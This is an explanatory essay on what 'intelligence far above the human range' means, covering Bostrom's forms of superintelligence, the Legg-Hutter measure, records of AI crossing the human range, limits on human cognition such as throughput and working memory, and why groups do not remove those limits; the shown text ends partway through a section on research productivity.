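# Intelligence far above the human range: what it could know and do

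## What does "far above the human range" mean?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. This breadth distinguishes it from machines that beat people at a single task, such as pocket calculators, which do arithmetic faster than any accountant, and chess programs, which have beaten world champions since the 1990s. The philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists who write about superintelligence want to know what such a system could discover and do, and what would remain beyond it.

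The human range on a task is the span from a weak human performer to the best one. The ceiling is the best performance any intelligence could reach, given the available evidence and the laws of physics. Headroom is the distance between the best human and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because an attentive child plays it perfectly. For most tasks, nobody knows how much headroom there is.

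### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The definition compares the machine with individuals, so a machine could meet it and still achieve less than ten thousand specialists working together. Good was mainly interested in the consequence that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but later writers kept his definition more or less intact.

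The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) describes a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book of the same title requires this only in many very general domains, and it divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

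A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A simulated scholar running at ten thousand times human speed would finish four years of doctoral work in about three and a half hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagined a planet with present-day technology and a million times the Earth's population. If one person in ten billion has Einstein's ability, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

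A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has met an example, so Bostrom reasoned from abilities that some people lack. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although they think normally in other respects, and extra time does little for them because they lack a specific talent. There may be other talents that every human lacks, and a mind that had them could do things that people cannot do in practice, however fast they think.

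Any of the three forms could build the other two, so in the long run they could achieve the same things, but they differ in what they can do directly. A collective, for instance, is best at work that divides into parts and loses much of its advantage on other work.

### Why IQ gives no scale above people

Saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 would be meaningless, because an IQ score shows how a person ranks against other people. Psychologists fix the scale by testing a large sample of people, setting the average at 100 and spreading the other scores so that 15 points correspond to one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of the population. It does not mean that they have 30 per cent more of any ability than the average person.

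The IQ scale also runs out of people to rank. On the bell curve it assumes, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and the top scorer among everyone who has ever lived would have an IQ of about 200. An IQ of 1,000 is sixty standard deviations above the average, where the curve predicts one person in a number with more than 780 digits, which is far larger than any population.

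IQ tests are also less reliable for machines than for people, as the computer scientists Legg and Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). People who are good at number series and shape puzzles tend to be good at other mental tasks, so a few puzzles can indicate general ability. But a program with routines only for those puzzles could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

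### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a scale of intelligence that makes no reference to people. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined each part mathematically. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to the action with an observation and a numerical reward.

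One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so an agent that always guesses one earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after several rounds and change its guess.

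The full measure adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which is to say a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game. The sign Σ means that one adds the results for every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe.
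- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra digit of program halves it, so a 10-digit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-digit one about a billionth.
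- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter could not give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so they gave simpler ones more weight. They were following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone, for example, continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but people who give answers like this score badly on intelligence tests.

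Some of the resulting scores are easy to estimate roughly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails in the others. A crude learner that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weighs each one against its experience so far, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Since no total reward exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, no agent can score above 1. Unlike IQ, the scale therefore has an upper limit that doesn't depend on human performance.

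Nobody can calculate a score exactly. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we must rule out every shorter program, and some of those keep running without producing an answer. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Searching may turn up shorter descriptions, but we can never be certain that the latest one is the shortest.

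The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter did this deliberately. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about how people use the word "intelligent". But ignoring computation gives the highest score to AIXI, which no physical computer could run, so the top of the scale is a poor guide to what a real machine might achieve.

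The weighting is more contentious. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would take a very long program to describe, so each adds almost nothing to the sum, and an agent could get much better at the work people care about with almost no change in its score. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of digits, but a difference of 20 digits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

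A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to turn the same mathematics into a practical test. Zenil defined superintelligence in a Nautilus interview, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), as flawless abstraction of the key features of data and flawless prediction wherever prediction is possible. The last condition is sensible, since even a perfect system cannot predict the toss of a fair coin. The team's test, described in *SuperARC* by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, gave language models 100 short strings of ones and zeros and asked for a formula that reproduces each string. A correct formula that compresses the string well can score nearly full marks. A formula that only lists the positions of the ones gets at most a tenth of the marks, and one that copies out the string gets at most a hundredth.

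ChatGPT-4.5 did best among the language models, scoring 0.042 out of 1. The newer ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude-4.5 found no correct formula and scored 0.000. The team's own method, which draws on the outputs of a very large stock of small programs, scored 1.000 by design. That method cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so on Legg and Hutter's informal definition it looks much like Deep Blue. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at their test and have no common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour. Abstraction and prediction are plausibly necessary for superintelligence, but a system could score perfectly on short strings and still be far from superintelligent.

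### Is there a single scale at all?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the journalist Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and Kelly sees no reason to expect that a correct order exists. He also argued that a designer cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that humans are truly general and want AI research to aim at specialisation.

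Kelly is right about the squirrel, but minds can be compared without a single dimension. Decision theorists have a standard test called dominance, which Dominitz and Manski explain this way: one action dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Similarly, if a task draws on six abilities, and one system is at least as good as another on all six and better on some, it is more able at that task however anyone weighs the six. Neither a human nor a squirrel is better overall, since each is better at something. But the human is clearly better at designing a bridge, which does not require memory for acorns. "Smarter than humans" can then mean better than humans at a stated list of tasks, and for a superintelligence that list covers nearly everything.

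Kelly grants that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but denies that any one entity will do everything better. That denial is a forecast about engineering and doesn't affect whether "far above the human range" makes sense. The argument from trade-offs only modestly supports the forecast. A general system may lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human at chess, and only the comparison with humans matters here. Kelly also observes that no single physical machine beats an average person at every physical task, but software is easier to combine than hardware. A program that can call on a calculator can do arithmetic as well as the calculator does, whereas bolting a crane to a racing car makes both work worse.

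Part of the objection is still useful. Someone who says a system is far above the human range should say at which tasks and by how much.

### How wide is the human range?

What counts as "far above" also depends on how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, has argued that it is very narrow. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and every possible mind, he puts a dull person and Einstein at almost the same point, because all humans share one brain design with small variations. The gap between the two looks enormous only in daily life, where we compare people with each other. If he is right, an AI that improved at a steady pace would spend a long time below the dullest human, then overtake Einstein very soon after passing that person.

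The essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* is by a writer who at first found this argument convincing, then saw historical records from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The researcher Katja Grace had assembled these records, which show how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
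| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet (sorting photographs by content) | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The dates when programs enter and leave the human range are both approximate. Chess programs entered it by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Their exit is harder to date, because Deep Blue's victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single match in 1997 does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. Poker programs also seem to have spent a long time within the human range. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a program called ORAC already played better than a first-time player in 1984 but worse than the top professionals,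 and superhuman poker programs appeared only in the late 2010s.

Go is the most telling case. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), AI took at most 19 years to get from the first attempts to beginner level, and more than 30 to get from beginner to superhuman. If Yudkowsky's picture applied to Go, the second step should have been shorter than the first.

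Years are an imperfect measure of distance, since they also depend on how many people worked on the problem and how fast computers improved. The human range could be a small part of all possible ability and still take decades to cross, if the rest takes far longer. So the records provide little evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about the scale of possible minds. But they are strong evidence against inferring that a small range will be crossed quickly, at least for single tasks and the methods of the time. ImageNet is the exception, but the range measured there was from an untrained adult to a trained one, which is a shorter distance than from beginner to champion.

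It is less clear whether general AI would follow the same pattern. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that it probably would, because if a system combines many skills that each pass through the human range gradually and at different times, its overall ability should not pass through much faster than the individual skills do. But the article adds that faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or additional training data, which need not arrive at a steady rate. All four cases in the table date from 2020 or earlier, before the current systems that learn many tasks at once, so they are fairly weak evidence about such systems.

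In late 2026, AI ability is still very uneven across tasks. Nautilus reported in June that an amateur using ChatGPT had solved a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but language models released months earlier had failed on every string in Zenil's test.

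## How narrow are the limits of a single human mind?

A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, a guest at a party can follow one conversation at a time, and most adults can keep three to five things in mind at once. Psychologists have been measuring limits like these since the 1950s. The results give some idea of how much room there could be above the human range. The limits may also explain why people find a greater mind hard to picture, since the easiest way to do it is to imagine our own sped up.

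### Ten bits a second

A person's throughput is the amount of information they take in, or turn into action, per second. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Two such questions can distinguish between four possibilities, three between eight, and twenty between about a million, which is why a good player of Twenty Questions usually finds out what the other player is thinking of.

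The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected throughput measurements from the better part of a century of research. One of their main examples is an expert typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

An English character carries only about one bit on average, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters. Most people type well below the expert's speed. In a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described by The New York Times (2024), the average was 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

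To check whether the typist's fingers were limiting the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at a sport in which competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In 2023 the American Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, of which he spent about 5.5 looking at the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Dividing 65 by 5.5 gives 11.8 bits a second, which is close to the typist's rate, although Cherry's hands had very little to do while he was looking.

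Even people famous for their memories stay within this range. The artist Stephen Wiltshire draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Zheng and Meister generously assumed that in 45 minutes he took in 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, and got every one right. That would be about 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits a second.

Their figures for other activities run from about 5 to 50:

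| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
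| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures are the least reliable. The figure for objects comes from a study in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most people could name two. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits, which makes 20 bits in half a second, but no one had to sustain that rate for even a minute. The figure for speech includes much that a listener could have guessed, so the true rate is lower. "Ten bits a second" is therefore a round number for estimates that span a factor of ten.

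That spread is tiny compared with the difference between what reaches people's senses and what they use. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has about six million cones, so one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, while the typist uses ten. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives that name to this ratio of about 100 million to one.

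The low rate also limits how much one person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, would accumulate less than four gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

People who take in the world like this tend to imagine a greater mind as one that still reads one page at a time, only faster. This describes Bostrom's speed superintelligence fairly well, but not a mind that could read a thousand pages at once and notice that page 12 of one book contradicts page 300 of another.

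### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the New York Times that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He said counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025, he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*.

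This is surely right as a point about the whole brain. Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to the task, so a key struck slightly harder adds nothing if the same letter appears. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Only the solver's choice of turn counts towards the 10 bits, not the work of finding a grip, coordinating the muscles and correcting the movement by touch.

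The ratio of 100 million to one needs similar care, because it compares the raw capacity of a sense organ with a count of useful choices. Such a gap is unsurprising in a security camera, which may record millions of bits a second to establish one bit, whether someone is at the door. It is still unclear why the brain needs billions of neurons for the slow final stage, in which it combines a few facts with its goals and decides.

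Zheng and Meister did consider unconscious processing, but only to ask how much the brain might store without our noticing. Their example was an experiment with kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly adapted to a world in which lines ran within about 20 degrees of the vertical instead of in every direction. Narrowing 180 degrees to 40 takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is some evidence that passive exposure teaches the visual system little, but it has no bearing on how much information a body needs to stay upright.

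The figure holds up much better for deliberate thought. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. But the figure measures only the choices a mind makes, not the thinking behind them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits in 600 seconds, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, whether the move is good or bad. A mind could therefore be far more intelligent than ours by making better choices at the same rate.

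People might also have a faster inner stream of plans and ideas that never shows in their behaviour. Jiang treats this as an open question, since every existing measurement relies on what people do with their bodies. Zheng and Meister are sceptical. They think our inner life feels richer than our speech because we could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and we mistake this for having them all at once. They call this the Musk illusion, after Elon Musk, who wants his company Neuralink to connect brains to computers because he finds communicating with his fingers too slow. They predict that he would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and a telephone would work just as well.

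### One decision at a time

The slowness of human thought would matter less if people could think many thoughts at once, but they have trouble with two. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second, would greatly narrow the gap between the rates of sensing and acting.

The standard experiment gives a participant two easy tasks in quick succession. A tone sounds, and the participant says whether it is high or low. Then a letter appears, and the participant presses one of two keys to identify it. If the letter comes a second after the tone, both responses are prompt. If it comes a tenth of a second after the tone, the spoken answer is still prompt but the key press is late, and the shorter the gap, the later it is. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The first task uses the ear and voice and the second uses the eye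 and hand, so the delay is not caused by waiting for a hand to become free.

The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that, in each task, a participant takes 0.1 seconds to perceive the signal, 0.2 to choose a response and 0.1 to carry it out. If the tone sounds at time zero, the participant is choosing a response to it from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. If the letter appears at 0.1 seconds, the participant has perceived it by 0.2 but cannot start choosing a key until 0.3. The key press therefore comes 0.1 seconds later than it would have without the tone.

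Zheng and Meister cite this delay as a sign that the brain's central processing is strictly serial. "Strictly" may be too strong, since people can walk and talk at the same time, presumably because walking takes little deliberate choice. But thinking that involves no movement also seems to be serial. A party guest's ears pick up every conversation in the room, yet the guest follows only one speaker, even though following more would be useful. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a powerful advantage.

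A shortage of neurons does not seem to be why people think about only one thing at a time. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most associated with planning, has enough to run 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit comes from evolutionary history. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place, so it has only one decision to make about where to go next. Human thought may have inherited that design. Zheng and Meister admit that this doesn't explain how the brain imposes the limit, and the historical part seems hard to test directly. If their explanation is right, though, the limit is a result of how animals evolved, and other kinds of intelligence need not share it.

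A system that could attend to every front at once would not be open to distraction as human generals are, or have to neglect one front to deal with another. We can easily miss this if we project the same habit onto a machine and imagine an opponent with one plan.

### Three to five things in mind

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about. Its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person refreshes them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The psychologist George Miller estimated in the 1950s that working memory holds seven items, give or take two. Later research lowered the estimate, and *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) gives three to five meaningful items for young adults.

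One reason for the higher estimate is that people rehearse. Someone who hears a list of words can repeat it silently to refresh each word before it fades. If they do, the test partly measures how fast they can repeat words. Experimenters block rehearsal by having people say something else during the test. *Applying how adults rehearse to understand how rehearsal may develop* describes an experiment in which Cowan and his colleagues played lists of words through headphones while participants whispered letters of the alphabet. People remembered the fewest words when they had to whisper a different letter after each one. But keeping track of the alphabet is itself a small task, so some of that loss probably came from interference. Whispering the same letter every time blocks rehearsal with less interference.

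What counts as one item in memory depends on what a person already knows. A chunk is a group of items that someone has learned to treat as one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises work by Chen and Cowan, who compared memory for single words with memory for pairs of words that participants had learned thoroughly beforehand. When participants could not rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or whether each chunk held one word or two.

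Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, thinks it is the ability to keep temporary links between things. He gave people word lists of various lengths and tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. This suggests that they remembered the words but lost track of where each one went.

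People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and this probably affects what they accept as an explanation. They feel they understand a theory with three principles better than one with forty interacting parts, which seems like a list. So they expect a superintelligence to find a short formula that everyone has missed. In some subjects there may be no short formula, and a mind that could hold more at once might find the forty-part theory natural.

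### Relating several things at once

If people are limited by how many links they can keep in mind at once, they should have particular trouble with problems in which every variable depends on the others. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005) by asking 30 academics to interpret graphs of interacting variables.

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in women and 4 in men, so that its effect differs by 6 points between the sexes. In a three-way interaction, that difference depends on a third variable, such as age. It might be 6 points among the young and zero among the old. In a four-way interaction, the influence of age on the difference depends in turn on a fourth variable, such as diet. A person who looks at one variable at a time will miss the pattern, so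 the usual method of splitting a problem into easy parts does not help much.

The academics did worse on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and no better than chance on five-way ones. They had the graphs in front of them, so they can't have failed just because they forgot the numbers. The experiment was small and used one rather artificial kind of problem, and people who worked with five-way interactions every day might improve. But the result fits well with Cowan's estimate of three to five items, which came from an entirely different test.

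When a war, a recession or a disease depends on six things jointly, it has no main cause, and the useful ability would be to see how the six combine. This limit on the human mind may be why people like to ask for a main cause, and why they imagine that a greater mind would be better at naming it.

### Chunks, notes and diagrams

People can still design airliners and write tax codes because they have good ways round these limits. The most natural is chunking. Speed is distance divided by time, but anyone who has learned to treat it as a single quantity can think about acceleration without keeping all the parts in mind. Memory athletes use a more elaborate method to memorise a pack of cards. They imagine placing the cards along a walk through a familiar neighbourhood, then retrace the walk to recall them.

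Chunks take time to learn, and they are useless for unfamiliar material, such as random letters for the typist. We also can't reason about the parts of a chunk without unpacking it. To work out how speed changes when a journey covers twice the distance in three times the time, we have to split speed back into distance and time and hold both in mind. The athlete's imaginary walk preserves the order of the cards very well, but it doesn't show how they are related.

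Writing stores information outside the head. It helps most when a problem can be divided into steps that each need only two or three items. Halford's five-way interactions are an example. If each variable has two values, there are 2⁵, or 32, numbers to compare. Subtracting them in pairs leaves 16 differences, and repeating the process leaves 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. A patient schoolchild could do these 31 subtractions and find the size of an interaction that was too complex for the academics.

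The time required roughly doubles with each added variable. At five seconds a subtraction, five variables take under three minutes. Ten variables need 1,023 subtractions and nearly an hour and a half. Twenty need more than a million, which is about six months of eight-hour days. A computer can do the arithmetic instantly, but someone still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. And the schoolchild can get the number without understanding how the five variables work together.

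Notes are also slow to consult. A reader's eye rests on one spot for about a quarter of a second and takes in seven to nine letters, so anyone working from a full page has to keep going back to reread what they have just forgotten.

Diagrams are quicker to take in because the early stages of vision process all parts of an image in parallel, so a graph with a hundred points can show a trend at a glance when a table of the same numbers does not. But a sheet of paper has only two dimensions, so further variables have to be shown with colours, symbols or extra panels, which the viewer must compare one by one. Halford's participants still failed at five variables, even with diagrams.

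### Are humans barely intelligent enough?

Measurements of human limits do not show how intelligent a mind could be. There is a well-known evolutionary argument against the assumption, which some people make because humans are so much more capable than any other animal, that the maximum can't be far above us. Bostrom made a version of this argument in his 2014 book, and a commenter on the web forum LessWrong set it out step by step in a discussion of a post by a writer called DragonGod.

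People today have much the same mental abilities as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago. On an evolutionary timescale, civilisation appeared almost as soon as anyone was capable of building it. Earlier hominids, who were only slightly less able, lived for millions of years without building one. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation requires. One commenter compares us to the first animals that crawled onto land with primitive lungs. Their descendants became immensely better at living there, so the abilities of the first arrivals did not show how well animals could live on land.

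This is a good reply to anyone who treats the human level as a natural upper limit on intelligence. It does not show how much higher intelligence could go, or how much the additional intelligence would achieve.

The timing is also a problem for the argument. If human abilities have not changed in 20,000 years, then people who could have built cities went well over 10,000 years without any. A harsh climate, sparse populations or a lack of crops may have held them back. In that case, our ancestors may have passed the minimum ability needed to build cities long before they built any, and "barely" is an exaggeration. Still, 10,000 years is a short time in evolution, so this weakens the argument only a little.

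A more serious objection is that a lack of individual intelligence may not have been what delayed civilisation. Another commenter suspects that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in being much more sociable, which let them build up a culture that now supplies much of what each person knows. If so, civilisation began when our ancestors became good enough at learning from one another, and its date is poor evidence of how clever any one of them had to be.

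*Evolution of the human brain*, a review of how primate brains developed, argues that a brain's layout and the time its signals take to travel inherently limit what it can do. Even if humans are near the best that brains can achieve, a machine made of other materials would not have to share those limits.

DragonGod's own objection is that humans are universal learners. On this view, the only concepts people cannot grasp are those too big for working memory, and pen and paper or a laptop can make up for that limit. A motivated person with enough time could then understand anything, and a greater mind would only understand it sooner. One commenter asked whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, and if not, of 80 or 90. If there is no sharp line, being a universal learner is a matter of degree, and some minds could be more universal than the cleverest human. Another asked which part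 of the argument a chimpanzee could not also have made when comparing itself with an ant.

DragonGod accepts that an AI might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human researchers centuries, but sees this as a smaller difference than the one between humans and chimpanzees. That may be true in principle, but in practice "enough time" can be longer than a human life. With thirty variables, the schoolchild's subtractions would take 170 years without sleep.

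## Why does adding people not remove those limits?

The simplest advantage of a group is that its members can work in parallel. A calculation that would take one schoolchild 170 years would take 170 schoolchildren about a year, because most of the subtractions do not depend on one another. The members also know different things, so a hospital can treat a patient who has both a broken hip and a weak heart. And they can correct one another. If three people each answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. With eleven such people, the figure rises to nearly 99 per cent.

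But every member still has the limits of a single mind. The 170 schoolchildren would find the size of the thirty-variable interaction, but none of them could hold the interaction in mind. Members have to share what they work out through speech or writing, which are slow, and a large group spends much of its time communicating.

### Pairs and newcomers

In a group of n people, each person could talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people have 45 pairs, 100 have 4,950, and 1,000 have 499,500. When a group grows tenfold, the number of pairs grows roughly a hundredfold.

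Some workers, such as fruit pickers, rarely need to talk to each other, but programmers writing parts of the same program have to agree on how the parts fit together. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This became known as Brooks's law, although he called it an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. His main reasons were that newcomers have to learn the project before they are useful, and that programming does not divide into pieces that people can finish without consulting each other.

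Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, enough for four weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need three weeks of teaching, which takes up half of the original programmers' time. During those three weeks the team completes 7.5 person-weeks of work instead of 15. Ten people then need another week and a quarter to do the remaining 12.5, so the project finishes slightly later than it would have without the newcomers. This estimate leaves out any extra time spent on coordination, although the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other has risen from 10 to 45. If 100 person-weeks had been left, the same newcomers would have cut the time from 20 weeks to about 12. Brooks's law is about projects that are nearly over, and it does not show that large teams are slower in general.

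### What a hierarchy loses

Organisations avoid most of the possible links by giving people managers. If a company of 100 has a director, nine managers and ten staff under each manager, it needs only 99 links instead of 4,950, and nobody has to deal regularly with more than eleven people.

Information is lost as it passes up through layers of managers. A manager who hears from ten people has to write a report short enough for the director to read along with eight others. If each manager passes on a tenth of what they hear, a director with two layers of managers below gets a hundredth of what the staff reported. Managers also have to decide what to leave out before anyone knows what is important. One employee may have noticed a fault in a product, and someone in another department may know of a change that would explain it. If both managers leave these details out as minor, no one will connect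 them.

### Ropes and shouting

The psychologist Ivan Steiner defined process loss as the gap between what a group could achieve, given its members' abilities, and what it does achieve. He divided it into coordination loss, when people fail to combine their efforts, and motivation loss, when they try less hard.

Steiner's classic example was an experiment by the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the results. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people together with 160 kg, and eight with 248 kg, about half the total for eight people pulling separately. Steiner noticed that the loss was proportional to the number of pairs. Two people lost about 9 kg, three lost 29 and eight lost 256. They form 1, 3 and 28 pairs, so the loss was about 9 kg per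 pair. This pattern cannot hold for all groups, because fifteen people would then exert no force at all.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the experiment with 17 groups of six students. Pairs pulled at 91 per cent of their combined individual strength, threes at 82 per cent and sixes at 78 per cent, so most of the loss came with the second and third person. They then blindfolded 36 other students and let them believe that people were pulling behind them, when assistants were only swaying the rope and making sounds of effort. The students pulled at 90 per cent of their full strength with one imaginary partner and at about 85 per cent with two or more. Because they were actually pulling alone, the loss came from trying less hard rather than from bad coordination.

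People may make less effort in a group than they do alone, which Latane and colleagues call social loafing. When they had students clap and shout as loudly as they could, groups of six produced only 40 per cent of the sum of the sound pressure each member could produce alone. Part of the shortfall came from loafing and part from poor coordination, such as voices peaking at different moments.

These experiments are good evidence that people often put in less effort in groups, at least when nobody can tell who did what. They are weaker evidence about coordination in intellectual work, because people pulling a rope have nothing to explain to each other and no tasks to divide.

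### More researchers, slower growth

Scientific research is a better test, because people do it in groups to get round the limits of individuals. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer or learn a narrower part of the subject and depend on colleagues for the rest. In one of his examples, the first microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was possibly the only person in the world who did.

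Jones looked for this burden in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between one patent and the next, which suggests that they were more specialised. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. That age was much the same in every field, even those with far more to learn. Jones argues that people will spend only so many years on training, so in those fields they specialise more and work in larger teams. Teams are therefore larger partly because people learn slowly.

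In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, which they define as the rate of economic growth that comes from new ideas, divided by the number of researchers. In the United States, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

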